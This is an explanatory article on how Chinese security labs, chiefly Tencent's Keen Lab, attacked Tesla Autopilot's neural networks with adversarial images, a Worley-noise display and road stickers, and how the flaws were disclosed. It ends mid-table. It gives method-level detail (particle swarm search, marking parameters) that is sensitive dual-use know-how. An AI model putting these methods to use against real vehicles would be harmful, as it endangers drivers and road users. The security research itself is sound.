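# Chinese security labs' attacks on Western AI products, and how they were disclosed

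## The laboratories, adversarial examples and coordinated disclosure

In 2019 Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* that a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection could lead a Tesla Model S into the oncoming lane while Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering. The neural network that finds lane lines in the camera image classified the stickers as a line, so the attack did not require breaking into the car's software.

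Since the late 2010s, security laboratories at several Chinese technology companies have attacked Western firms' AI products with adversarial examples, inputs altered so that a model gives a wrong output, and published their findings. This work combines machine-learning research on such inputs with computer security, where researchers have long had procedures for telling a vendor, the company that makes a product, about a flaw before telling everyone else. They developed those procedures for errors in code, which a vendor can correct. Much of the disagreement over these cases arises because a model that mistakes a sticker for a lane has no faulty line of code to correct.

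### The laboratories

A corporate security lab is a research team that looks for weaknesses in its company's products and those of other firms. Tencent, best known for the messaging app WeChat, owns four relevant labs.

Keen Security Lab began in January 2016, when Keen Team, a well-known group of security researchers, joined Tencent. It made its early name at Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams break into current software for prizes, and had won eight titles there by 2016. It first studied operating systems, applications, cloud computing and smart devices. In 2019 Tencent founded a second team, Zhuque Lab, under its Security Platform Department, which has worked on AI security from the start. Zhuque Lab now works on language models, AI agents and the detection of AI-generated content. In January 2026 it published an analysis of malicious add-ons for AI coding assistants.

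Xuanwu Lab has also moved toward AI, from more traditional security research. Its older posts, signed "Tencent Security Xuanwu Lab", analyze flaws in Adobe's PDF reader, the WinRAR archive program and Apple's operating systems. The newer ones are signed "Tencent Xuanwu Lab" and deal largely with AI. In August 2026 the lab's front page led with its own AI system, which had solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks on CyberGym, a benchmark of work on software vulnerabilities. The fourth Tencent group, Blade Team, covered a wider range of subjects. Black Hat's 2021 speaker profile *Bo Zhang* lists the fields of the team's technical leader as connected devices, phones, cloud infrastructure and AI, and credits him with helping to build and run Tencent's own intrusion detection system.

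Baidu, the Chinese search company, had a comparable team called X-Lab within Baidu Security. *Advbox* (Goodman, Hao and colleagues, 2020) describes the lab's open-source toolbox for generating adversarial examples. The toolbox works on models built with PaddlePaddle, Baidu's own machine-learning framework, and with foreign frameworks such as PyTorch and Keras. Later cases also involve Qihoo 360, a Beijing security software company, and RealAI, a Tsinghua University spin-off that works on AI security.

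Qihoo 360 and RealAI sell security, so a striking attack on another company's product is good advertising for them. Tencent's reasons are less direct. Keen Security Lab says that Tencent applies the research to its own products, and that work on connected devices and cars serves the company's strategy of connecting everything to the internet. The web page that accompanies the lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* adds a commercial motive, partnerships with manufacturers of software, hardware and cars. Reputation also matters to the labs. Zhuque Lab lists NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft among the vendors it has helped to fix critical vulnerabilities, and points to their public acknowledgements. The labs wrote these accounts of themselves to impress, but the accounts explain why a lab would care about a vendor's thanks as well as its money.

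Tencent also had a financial tie to Tesla. It paid $1.78 billion for 5% of the carmaker in March 2017, according to Fortune's *The Chinese Maker of WeChat Is Now One of Tesla’s Biggest Shareholders* (2017). When Keen announced a new Tesla hack four months later, Shen (2017) mentioned the investment in the headline, *This Tesla Investor’s Tech Team Just Hacked the Model X*. Keen had published its first attack on a Tesla in September 2016, so the investment cannot explain why the lab chose the carmaker. But it makes Tesla an unusual test of how a Western vendor treats a Chinese lab, because from 2017 the lab's owner stood to lose money if Tesla did.

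University groups attack the same kinds of product for different reasons. For example, Li, Ji and colleagues at Zhejiang University, with co-authors at three American universities, tested commercial image-detection services in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019). Such a group answers to academic reviewers and has no competing product to sell. State bodies run vulnerability databases and make the rules on who must report a flaw to whom.

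In practice, companies, universities and the state are not fully separate. Tao Wei, the head of X-Lab, was an associate professor at Peking University before he joined Baidu, according to InfoconDB's *Liu Yan (Dou Goodman)*. RealAI came out of a university. Chinese reporting rules, covered in a later section, also connect companies to the state, whatever their researchers intend.

### Adversarial examples

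Take a model *f* that assigns a label to an image *x*, and suppose that it gives the correct label *y*. To the model the image is a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An attacker looks for a small change *d* to those numbers such that

*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖*d*‖ measures the size of the change, for example as the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is a limit low enough that a person sees no difference. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong label *t* in advance and needs *f*(*x* + *d*) = *t*.

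Keen Security Lab illustrates the idea with a picture that has become standard in the field, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the researchers add a faint layer of computed noise, the photograph looks the same to a person, but the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Because the network is far more confident in the wrong label than it was in the right one, a product could not catch the error by rejecting low-confidence answers.

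The noise is far from random. During training, a network's developers use a loss function *J*, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient of *J* with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

*d* = ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*(*x*, *y*)).

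In a simple model whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, the change shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of pixels, while the change to each pixel stays at ε. In an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels, a change too small to see can therefore shift the score by a large amount.

Computing the gradient this way requires access to the model itself. In the Baidu X-Lab talk *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, Hao (2020) calls this white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's structure and parameters, the easy case. Commercial products rarely reveal those details. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs, and has to find *d* by other means.

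An attacker who can only query a model can estimate its gradient by changing a pixel slightly, submitting the image, noting how the output changes, and repeating this for the other pixels. The frames that Keen took from the Tesla's camera measure 1280 by 960 pixels, or about 1.2 million in all, so a naive estimate with two queries per pixel would need about 2.5 million queries for a single step. Practical methods need fewer, but the number of queries remains the main obstacle. A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker builds an adversarial example on a substitute model, whose gradients he can compute directly, and then uses it on the target in the hope that both models make the same mistake. Hao's talk applied this idea to cloud services that classify images.

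These terms describe what an attacker knows about the model, not how much of the product he controls. Keen fully controlled the Autopilot computer in its test car and could feed pictures straight into the network. It still treated the network as a black box, because Tesla had converted the calculations to a compact 8-bit form and compiled parts of the network into files that the researchers could not readily interpret.

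Attacks also differ in where the attacker makes the change. In a digital attack, the attacker edits the numbers that enter the model. A physical adversarial example consists of real objects, such as stickers on a road, and reaches the model through the product's own camera. If *s* is the scene and *c* is the camera and its image processing, the attacker can only change *s* into another scene *s*′, and needs *f*(*c*(*s*′)) to be wrong. This is much harder than a digital attack. Keen Security Lab points out that nobody can alter every pixel of a real scene, and that even within a small patch the shape and brightness of the pattern are difficult to control. The limit ε also loses its meaning, because a sticker's success depends on whether a driver would notice it, which can't be calculated with a formula.

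A physical adversarial example matters more to a vendor than a digital one because it works from outside, on the product as sold. A digital example proves that the model has a weakness, but an attacker may need access to the inside of the product to use it against a customer.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw to the vendor in private and publishing it after the vendor has had time to respond. Two international standards describe the practice. In ISO/IEC 29147, ISO (2018) sets out how vendors should receive reports and publish information about fixes; it confirmed the text in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers what the vendor does in between. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled such reports for decades, adapts the second standard into six phases in CERT/CC's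 *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*:

1. Discovery: a researcher finds a vulnerability.
2. Reporting: the researcher sends a report to the vendor or, if necessary, to a coordinator, a third party that brings the two sides together.
3. Validation and prioritisation: the vendor or coordinator checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against others.
4. Remediation: the vendor develops and tests a fix, ideally a software patch.
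5. Public awareness: the researcher, the vendor and any coordinator publish advisories.
6. Deployment: whoever runs the product installs the fix.

Other versions divide the process differently. A document on cases with several vendors from BSI, the British standards body, includes a preparation stage before the first report arrives and a post-release stage after the fix is out. The order of the last two phases in CERT/CC's version reflects ordinary software, where users must hear about a patch before they can install it. A carmaker that sends updates over the air can update most cars before anything is published.

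CERT/CC's list has no separate phase for credit, though credit may be most of the reward for a corporate lab. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* reports that two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), want vendors to state in advance how far they will acknowledge researchers and how long an embargo on publication will last. The agencies also recommend a "safe harbor", a promise that researchers who act in good faith will not face action under hacking laws, and advise against blanket non-disclosure agreements. A foreign lab has particular reason to want such terms in writing, since it has less recourse if the vendor turns hostile.

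AI products cause difficulty in the third and fourth phases. A vendor can usually reproduce a software flaw, which is an error in code, and write a patch. A model flaw is a wrong output that comes from what the model has learned. The vendor may reproduce it and still deny that it is a vulnerability, a dispute that a later section covers. If the vendor accepts it, the remedy may be new training data or an extra check elsewhere in the product. CERT/CC's wording permits such remedies because it allows "other mechanisms" besides a patch.

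When a vendor accepts a software flaw, the flaw often receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program defines this as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, which lets different parties be sure they are discussing the same one. The number contains a year and a sequence of at least four digits, as in CVE-2014-12345. According to the program's *About CVE Records*, it is accompanied by a brief description and references to reports or advisories. Under the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, only authorised organisations may assign the numbers. A vendor can be one of them, and then has the first opportunity to number flaws in its own products. A CVE number gives a researcher a public record of the flaw that others can look up and cite.

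### Keen and Tesla before 2019

Keen and Tesla had been through this process more than once before the stickers. In September 2016, Keen Security Lab's *Car Hacking Research* (2016) announced remote control of an unmodified Model S, both parked and moving. The researchers had entered over a wireless connection and reached the CAN bus, the internal network that carries commands between a car's components. They had reported the details privately, and Tesla's security team had confirmed them. A day after the announcement, Tesla told Reuters that it had patched the bugs, as Fortune (2016) reported. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, says that Tesla sent out an update ten days after receiving the research and introduced code signing, a check that new firmware really comes from Tesla. The following summer Keen got past that check. Keen Security Lab's *New Car Hacking Research* (2017) says that Tesla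 confirmed every bug in the new report and delivered patches over the air in July, before the lab went public, and that most active cars already had them. Nie, Liu and colleagues presented the technical details in *Over-the-Air* at the Black Hat security conference in 2018, along with a break-in to the Autopilot computer, which they believed was the first anyone had shown. One of the flaws, in a component from the chipmaker Nvidia, was assigned the number CVE-2017-6261 with help from both Tesla and Nvidia. The lab publicly thanked Tesla's security team in 2016 and 2017. All of these were software flaws, which Tesla could fix with new code.

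## The 2019 study of Tesla Autopilot

By 2019 Keen Security Lab had broken into Tesla's Autopilot computer and could run its own code on it. In a study published that March, the lab used this access to examine how the computer turned camera images into decisions, and whether objects outside the car could cause wrong decisions. The researchers started the wipers of a dry car by showing its camera a picture, and used stickers on the road to lead a car into the oncoming lane. They also steered a car with a wireless gamepad, but this required breaking into the car's software instead of fooling a model, so a later section covers it with other software flaws.

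### The car and its networks

Keen Security Lab studied a Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. A program named "vision" processed images from all the cameras. The researchers reconstructed how it worked by reading its compiled code and watching it run, and cautioned that their reconstruction might not match Tesla's design.

The cameras recorded a wider range of brightness than the neural networks could accept, so the software compressed that range in each frame before the frame reached a network, a step known as tone mapping. The lens, the sensor and the tone mapping therefore each altered the appearance of a real object in front of the car before it could affect the network.

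The researchers were surprised that one large network handled most of the processing at the time. It took in a preprocessed image and produced many outputs at once, which other code used to track cars, objects and lane lines and to build a map of the surroundings. Because the outputs share much of the network, retraining it to correct one could make others worse, so Tesla would have to check those too.

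Tesla used a separate, much simpler network to detect rain. Most cars with automatic wipers have an optical sensor that measures light reflected inside the windshield, and the reflection weakens when drops land on the glass. Tesla instead used images from a fisheye camera with a 120-degree view. The network, which Tesla's files describe as a rain classifier, estimated the probability of moisture on the windshield as a number between 0 and 1. Keen called this number the "rainy score". Tesla had released these automatic wipers in software update 2017.50.3, so the feature was still new when the lab examined it.

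Keen started with the wipers because few steps separated the image from the action. A controller set the wiper speed based on the rain score, the driver's sensitivity setting and some other conditions, and another program passed the command to the wiper motor. Lane keeping also involved tracking and planning, so a failed attack there would have been harder to diagnose.

### The wiper attack inside the computer

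Keen wanted the wipers to start when the windshield was dry. It began with a digital attack.

The researchers inserted their own code at two points in the running program. The first piece of code replaced the camera image with one of their choice just before the software passed it to the rain network. The second read the score the network returned. The researchers counted an image as a successful adversarial example if its score reached a threshold (Keen Security Lab gives 0.25 as an example). They could now test any image on Tesla's own network, though they still could not compute the network's gradient.

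Each test took at least one second because the researchers had to upload the image to the car and wait for the result. This delay determined which methods they could use.

One method they tried was ZOO, short for zeroth order optimization, from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*. It uses the pixel-by-pixel estimate described earlier, with one trial just above and one just below each pixel's value:

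∂*f*/∂*xⱼ* ≈ [*f*(*x* + *h eⱼ*) − *f*(*x* − *h eⱼ*)] / 2*h*,

where *f* is the score, *h* is a small amount and *eⱼ* stands for a change to pixel *j* only. Chen and colleagues work out the cost for Inception-v3, a large image classifier. Its input has 299 × 299 pixels with three color values each, or 268,203 numbers, so a single complete gradient takes 536,406 evaluations. On a graphics processor each evaluation takes tens of milliseconds. At Keen's rate of one per second, the same gradient would take more than six days, and a gradient for a full 1280 by 960 camera frame would take about 28 days. An attack usually needs many gradients.

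ZOO avoids the full calculation by updating a few pixels at a time, starting with those that matter most. Mosli, Wright and colleagues (2019) write in *They Might NOT Be Giants* that it still needs hundreds of thousands of queries. At one second per query, a hundred thousand would take nearly 28 hours.

Keen also tried a transfer attack from a substitute model. The substitute had to be trained on the target's outputs, and each output again took at least a second. The researchers tried to speed up the training by taking larger steps, but the results were not good enough.

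They settled on particle swarm optimization, a search method that needs no gradient. James Kennedy and Russell Eberhart developed it as a simulation of birds looking for food. The method keeps a group of candidate solutions, called particles, and moves each one toward the best solutions found so far. In Keen's attack, each particle was a noise pattern *d* the same size as the image, and its quality was the rain score of the image with that noise added.

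Keen Security Lab describes this movement in words. In the standard form, which Mosli and colleagues set out, a particle *i* at position *dᵢ* also has a velocity *vᵢ*, and both change in every round *t*:

*vᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *w* *vᵢ*(*t*) + *c*₁*r*₁ [*g* − *dᵢ*(*t*)] + *c*₂*r*₂ [*pᵢ* − *dᵢ*(*t*)]

*dᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *dᵢ*(*t*) + *vᵢ*(*t* + 1)

Here *g* is the best noise pattern that any particle has found, and *pᵢ* is the best that particle *i* has found. The weight *w* sets how much of its previous movement a particle keeps. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ set how strongly the two best patterns attract the particle, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1 that keep the particles from all making the same move.

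In a made-up example, a particle's noise at one pixel is 100 and its velocity is 20. The particle's best pattern so far had 200 at that pixel, and the swarm's best had 400. With *w* = 0.7, *c*₁ = *c*₂ = 1.5, *r*₁ = 0.4 and *r*₂ = 0.6, the new velocity is 14 + 180 + 90 = 284, so the noise becomes 384. The algorithm updates every other pixel the same way, and then the car scores the whole pattern once. Estimating the full gradient takes two trials per pixel, while a particle needs only one trial per round, regardless of image size.

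Keen started 50 particles as random noise, with every value below 1,000 in a signed 16-bit format that runs up to 32,767. If the trials ran one after another, a round took at least 50 seconds, so an hour would allow at most 72 rounds. A single full-frame gradient estimate would use as many trials as 49,152 rounds.

Particle swarm optimization isn't guaranteed to find the best possible pattern. Mosli and colleagues argue that it still suits black-box attacks because it quickly finds a good solution, which is all an attacker needs. Keen only needed a pattern that scored high enough to pass the wiper threshold.

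One run of the search raised the rain score of a dry image from 0.0113 to 0.8204, more than three times the example threshold. According to Keen Security Lab, the edited and original images were hard to tell apart by eye. When the researchers fed the edited image to the car with the automatic wipers on, the wipers ran very fast. This test covered the controller as well as the network, and Tesla's other conditions for starting the wipers did not block the false result.

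Keen says only that the score rose after "several iterations". It does not give the number of rounds, the values of *w*, *c*₁ and *c*₂, the number of images it tried, or how often the search succeeded. It also does not compare the optimized pattern with random noise of the same strength, so a reader cannot tell how much of the rise came from the search. The result shows that a small change to at least one ordinary image could make the rain network's score badly wrong.

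### From edited images to a display

The noise pattern covered the whole frame, so it didn't correspond to anything in a real scene. Keen Security Lab therefore confined the noise to a small patch of the image. The rain score fell but stayed above the threshold. Even the patch was too difficult to reproduce with a real object. The researchers also tried to limit the number of points changed, but the results were disappointing.

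Fooling the rain network with a roadside object was harder than some earlier physical attacks. An attacker can fool a model that recognizes road signs by putting stickers on the sign, since the model's answer depends mainly on that part of the image. The rain network judged the entire image, because raindrops can land anywhere on a windshield. A roadside object would fill only a small part of the image, and the rest would still show a dry windshield.

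Keen had been searching for a noise pattern *d* that fooled the network, then trying to reproduce the pattern outside the car. Now it put an electronic display in front of the camera and searched for a picture to show on it. In the notation of the previous section, Keen optimized *f*(*c*(*s*′)) directly instead of *f*(*x* + *d*), where *s*′ is the scene with the display and *c* is the camera with its image processing. The score that the car returned therefore already included the effect of any blurring, distortion or change in brightness. Keen called this method "end to end adversarial example generation".

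The researchers first tried images of salt-and-pepper noise, which consists of scattered black and white pixels, and then a color version, but the score hardly changed. They suspected that the camera's resolution was too low to capture such fine detail. The fisheye lens made this worse because its distortion greatly shrank the display's share of the image. Several pixels on the screen may have merged into one camera pixel, averaging the black and white dots to gray.

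Worley noise, a texture from computer graphics, worked much better. A program scatters points at random over an image and sets the brightness of each pixel according to its distance from the nearest point. The result has rounded cells that can resemble stone, water or biological tissue. The cells are large enough to remain visible in a coarse camera image. The texture also suits an automatic search, because a program can generate it from a few settings instead of more than a million separate pixel values. Keen does not list the settings it adjusted or name the search algorithm it used at this stage.

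When Keen displayed a Worley-noise picture on a television, the wipers responded as if someone had sprinkled water on the windshield. Keen thought the rain network might depend mainly on texture, which would explain why a water-like pattern had the same effect as real drops. This is plausible, but the lab did not test it, for example by trying other textures with cells of the same size.

For a real attack, Keen suggested placing a display at the roadside or on the back of another vehicle, and noted that many taxis in China already carry advertising screens in the rear window. Keen tested an easier setup. In a reply that Keen published with its summary of the study, Tesla described it as a television directly in front of the windshield. Keen did not report the rain score, screen size, distance or lighting conditions for this test, or any test with a moving car. The experiment supports the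 claim that a real object could trigger the wipers through the car's own camera, but provides little evidence that a screen on a passing taxi would do so.

The harm is also limited, since wipers that start on a dry windshield are mostly a nuisance. Stopping them in heavy rain would be more dangerous, but Keen did not report trying it. The attack was mainly useful as practice for attacking the lane system, where a wrong output could move the car.

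### Hiding a lane

Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that keeps a car in its lane, relied on the large shared network. For each camera image, the network produced a grid of 416 by 640 values that marked the lane lines it found. Further code blurred the edges, joined the marked points into curves, removed false detections and determined the type of each line. The car then placed the lines on an internal map, which a controller used to steer. Keen Security Lab did not analyze the controller in detail, reasoning that an attacker who could change the detected lanes could change the car's path whatever the controller did.

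The researchers first tried to make the car miss a real lane line. They ruled out covering the line or blinding the camera because no lane detector works under those conditions, so success would reveal nothing about Tesla's model.

As with the wipers, they replaced the image before it reached the network and then read the output. They needed to know which part of the picture corresponded to a detected line. They found by experiment that they could match the output grid to the 960 by 1280 camera frame by adding 48 empty rows above the grid and 16 below it, which made it 480 by 640, and then doubling both dimensions. They could then focus on the line and the area around it and ignore the rest of the image. They also built perspective into the search, because a mark on the road looks smaller and narrower the farther away it is.

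Keen tried several optimization methods on these images. Strong noise on the left lane line made it disappear from the network's output, but with weaker noise the network detected the line almost as well as before. Patches around the line also made it disappear. Keen then put similar patches on a real road, and the left line disappeared from the car's central screen while the right one remained.

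This was the smallest change that had worked, and Keen thought a driver would notice it. The lab concluded that the lane detector was robust, and that an attacker would struggle to disable it on a moving Tesla with inconspicuous markings. It suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lane lines. Security researchers seldom write much about failed attacks, so Keen deserves credit for reporting this one in detail. The result also gave the researchers the idea for their next attack.

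### Creating a false lane

A lane detector can miss a real line or report one that does not exist, and reducing one error can increase the other. If a network has learned to recognize a line from a few worn fragments, it may also accept fragments that were never part of a line. Keen Security Lab had difficulty making Autopilot miss a real line, so it asked whether the system might easily be made to detect a false one.

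The researchers began with a digital test, painting three tiny squares into a picture from the car's camera. The network detected a lane there with high confidence. They do not describe any optimization for this step. Their account suggests that they placed the squares by hand, though the search methods from the wiper attack may have helped them choose the squares.

A single edited picture does not prove that a car would leave its lane. Sato, Shen and colleagues explain why in *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), using figures from OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that they attacked with printed road patches. OpenPilot limits how far the steering can turn in each hundredth of a second, so at 45 miles per hour, fooling the system in one frame can shift the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimeters. An attack has to keep working from frame to frame while the car turns and the camera's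 view changes. Tesla's limits may differ, but the same reasoning applies to any car that steers gradually.

Keen then pasted "some small stickers" on the ground at a real intersection. Lane lines stop at an intersection, so a car going straight has to pick up a new set on the far side. The stickers filled part of the gap, and the car, in Autosteer mode, treated them as a continuation of the line on its right. It ignored the true left-hand line of its lane on the far side. By the middle of the intersection, it had moved far enough left to mistake that line for its right-hand one, so it kept to the left of the line and continued into the lane for oncoming traffic.

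Keen's report describes much of this sequence in terms of what the car "would" do, which leaves some doubt about how fully the lab tested it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), a study of attacks on road-sign recognition, notes that the false lane had not yet been demonstrated in real driving conditions. However, the report includes a photograph taken inside the car during the test, and Keen states in its summary that the stickers caused the vehicle to enter the reverse lane. Tesla did not dispute this behavior in its reply. The car most likely did cross over, in a test that Keen had staged for the purpose.

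Keen does not state how many stickers it used on the road, how large they were or how far apart. CyberScoop's *‘Small stickers’ were enough to trick a Tesla’s autopilot* reported that the researchers had placed three stickers over road markings. But in Keen's report, the number three refers only to the squares in the edited picture, and the researchers put the road stickers where there were no lane lines. MIT Technology Review wrote only of "a series of small stickers", and FreightWaves' *Researchers trick Tesla Autopilot using stickers on the road* also gave no number.

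It is also uncertain how visible the stickers were. Schneier (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*, called them unobtrusive based on the published photograph. Keen had to circle them in red to point them out, which supports him. But Keen did not ask drivers whether they would notice the stickers at normal speed. It had been stricter about the patches that hid a lane, which it rejected because a driver might notice them.

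Keen omits the details that matter most for judging the danger, including the car's speed, the number of runs and the success rate. The lane attack might have worked on every run or only on the one in the video. Keen also doesn't report how long the car took to leave its lane, so a reader can't compare that time with a driver's reaction time. Sato and colleagues later tested their own lane attack in 80 scenarios from recorded drives. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases, and the car left its lane in 0.903 seconds or less on average. They put a driver's average reaction time at 2.5 seconds. However, their attack was a different one, designed with full knowledge of OpenPilot's model, so their results don't show how fast or reliable Keen's attack on Tesla Autopilot was.

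Sato and colleagues also objected that Keen had tested Autopilot outside its intended conditions, since lane-centering systems are meant for roads with lane lines and the stickers were on a stretch without any. They added that Keen had not generated the stickers systematically. The second criticism is fair, and it makes the false lane a weaker example of machine-learning research than the wiper attack, although the false lane became far better known. The first is less convincing as reassurance, because drivers cross intersections all the time, and in Keen's test Autosteer stayed on and kept steering.

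Keen attributed the weakness partly to the design around the network. In its experiment, the car steered by camera-based lane recognition alone, with no effective check on where the lane led. The lab argued that a car on ordinary roads needs to recognize an oncoming lane, and that a Tesla with this ability could have ignored the stickers even after its network had classified them as a line. Such a check could work with an imperfect lane detector, but it would need a reliable way to identify the oncoming lane. If it relied on the same camera images, an attacker could try to fool it too.

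### Preparing an attack and deploying it

Keen Security Lab stresses that the wiper and lane attacks do not require anyone to break into the target car, which is true of their deployment. An attacker needs a display within the fisheye camera's view, or some stickers and a few minutes at an intersection. The attacks can work on a car that has every software patch installed and no network connection, and the car's logs may contain no trace of an intruder.

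Preparing the attack took much more than carrying it out. Keen used a software flaw to gain the highest level of access to the computer in its own car. It then analyzed Tesla's program, found the right places to insert its code, and ran many images through the networks. Few people could have done this in 2019. Some coverage confused the two stages. CyberScoop's article began by attributing the car's move into the opposite lane to a vulnerability in Tesla's firmware that gave outsiders remote control of the steering. The stickers caused that move, and the remote control was a separate finding.

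The difference affects who could carry out an attack and how a vendor could stop it. One skilled group can do the preparation once and pass the result to people with no technical knowledge, who only need a picture file or a plan for placing stickers. The attackers also do not need access to the victim's car in advance. Sato and colleagues assume that an attacker buys or rents a car of the same model and studies it, and they cite Keen's work as proof that this is possible with a Tesla. Because a carmaker installs the same networks in many cars, the attacker can practice on what is effectively the same target, which is easier than a transfer attack between different networks.

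The wiper attack depended more on Keen's special access than the lane attack did. The access gave the researchers an exact score after each wiper trial. An attacker without it could only watch the wipers, which would not move until the score had passed the threshold, so the search would have almost nothing to guide it at the start. The car shows detected lane lines on its central screen, so an attacker could lay out stickers, look at the screen and try again without breaking in, though this would be slow. In a later paper, *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues from Keen and academia called manual placement "very labor-intensive and error-prone" and automated the search.

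Fixing the software flaws used to prepare an attack therefore makes new attacks harder to develop, but does not disable existing ones. According to Keen Security Lab, Tesla's 2018.24 release fixed the flaw that had given Keen access. The pictures and stickers would stop working only if Tesla changed the networks enough or added checks elsewhere, and Keen names no release that did either. Keen reports no tests on a second car or on newer software, though it published the study a year after many of the cars on the road had begun to receive later versions.

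## The 2021 follow-up on false lanes

In August 2021, Jing and colleagues from Keen Security Lab and academic partners presented a follow-up study at USENIX Security, a leading American computer security conference. They had developed an automatic way to find the least conspicuous marking that a Tesla would still accept as a lane line. They also measured how the car responded to such markings on the road, a subject on which the 2019 study had given few figures.

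Five of the eight authors worked at Keen, one of them jointly with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Two others were at Hong Kong Polytechnic, and Ting Wang was at Pennsylvania State University. Public bodies in Hong Kong and mainland China and a Tencent research fund supported the work. Three grants from the US National Science Foundation partly supported Wang.

The team used the same car model, Autopilot hardware and software version as Keen's earlier study. They describe their work as the first investigation of lane detection in a real vehicle and do not cite Keen's 2019 report. They also do not date their road tests, so some of these may come from experiments that Keen had already made public.

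### A detector that is too sensitive

Many attacks on image recognition make a model overlook something, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. Jing and colleagues argue that Tesla's lane detector had the opposite fault, because it was so good at finding lane lines that it also accepted marks no driver would mistake for a lane line. Keen had suspected this in 2019, after failing to hide a real line from the detector with anything inconspicuous.

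The 2021 experiments measured how little evidence Tesla's network needed to accept a line, but not how many real lines a stricter network would have missed. It therefore remains unclear whether Tesla had struck a bad balance between missing real lines and accepting false ones. Such errors also occur without an attacker. *LanEvil* (2024) treats shadows and tire marks as illusions that lane detectors encounter in ordinary traffic.

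As in 2019, the researchers fed pictures into Tesla's network and read the lane image it produced. They covered the three front cameras in different combinations and found that only the main one affected the lane image.

The wiper attack had produced a noise pattern that nobody could build. This time the researchers considered only markings that a person could lay on a road, which they described with eight numbers, mostly in centimeters. They then calculated where each marking would appear in the picture. For a point *X* to the side of the camera, *Y* above or below it and *Z* ahead of it, the pixel coordinates are

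*u* = *Fₓ* *X*/*Z* + *cₓ* and *v* = *c*ᵧ − *F*ᵧ *Y*/*Z*,

where the *F* values express the camera's focal length in pixels and the *c* values mark the center of the image. The researchers brightened the pixels inside the resulting shape, ran the picture through Tesla's network and gave the marking a score:

*S* = *L* / *M*.

*L*, the visibility of the false lane, is the total brightness of all lane pixels in the output, where a brighter pixel means higher confidence from the network. *M*, the visibility of the marking, is the added brightness multiplied by the number of pixels the marking covers. A marking that produces no false lane scores zero.

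The researchers used five pictures from the car's camera to search for the best marking. No lane had been detected on the relevant side in any of them beforehand. The table shows the results for the first picture, of clean ground, and the fifth, of dirty ground.

| Parameter | Meaning | Image 1 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *wid* | Width of a marking | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| *len* | Length of a marking | 117 cm | 83 cm |
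| *D*₁ | Distance ahead of the camera | 15.30 m | 10.14 m |
| *D*₂ | Distance to the side of the camera | 2.23 m | 2.38 m |
| *D*₃ | Gap between markings | not used | not used |
| Δ*G* | Added brightness, out of 255 | 12 | 25 |
| θ | Rotation | 0° | 0° |
| *n* | Number of markings | 1 | 1 |
| *S* | Score | 579 | 108 |

In image 1, a line as wide as a fingertip was enough to produce a false lane, though it was lighter than the ground by less than 5% of the brightness scale. Its score was 579, meaning that the false lane's total brightness was 579 times the brightness added to the picture. The two sums measure different things, so the score is useful only for comparing markings.

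Image 5 scored less than a fifth as much as image 1, almost entirely because its marking was more visible. On flat ground, a marking's width in the image shrinks roughly with distance and its length with the square of distance, so the number of pixels it covers varies as *wid* × *len* / *D*₁³. By the figures in the table, the marking in image 5 was about five times as visible as the one in image 1, so the two false lanes must have been about equally strong. The attack also worked on dirty ground, but it needed a more visible marking.

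Jing and colleagues attribute the high scores to clean ground. But image 2, which had a marking 5 cm wide, also showed clean ground and scored only 177. Other objects were visible in images 2, 3 and 5, but not in the two images that scored above 500. Five images are too few to separate the effect of dirt from that of other objects.

The score also simplifies human vision. *M* adds up brightness, but a driver may notice even a faint straight edge or out-of-place streak. The researchers call their markings nearly invisible but did not show them to drivers.

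### The search for the best marking

With one unrotated marking, the search had to set only five values. The researchers left out the number of markings because it can only be a whole number and would have complicated the mathematics. They also left out the angle because an attacker would choose it based on where he wanted the car to go.

They compared five search methods on image 1. Each method improved 30 candidate markings over 30 rounds.

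| Method | How a candidate changes | Follows higher scores | Shares results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beetle antennae search | Tests two opposite changes and moves toward the better one | yes | no |
| Particle swarm optimization | Moves toward its own best marking and the group's best | yes | yes |
| Beetle swarm optimization | Combines the two movements above | yes | yes |
| Artificial bee colony | Searches at random near good markings and abandons those that stop improving | no | yes |
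| Simulated annealing | Tries a random nearby change and sometimes accepts a worse one, less often as time passes | no | no |

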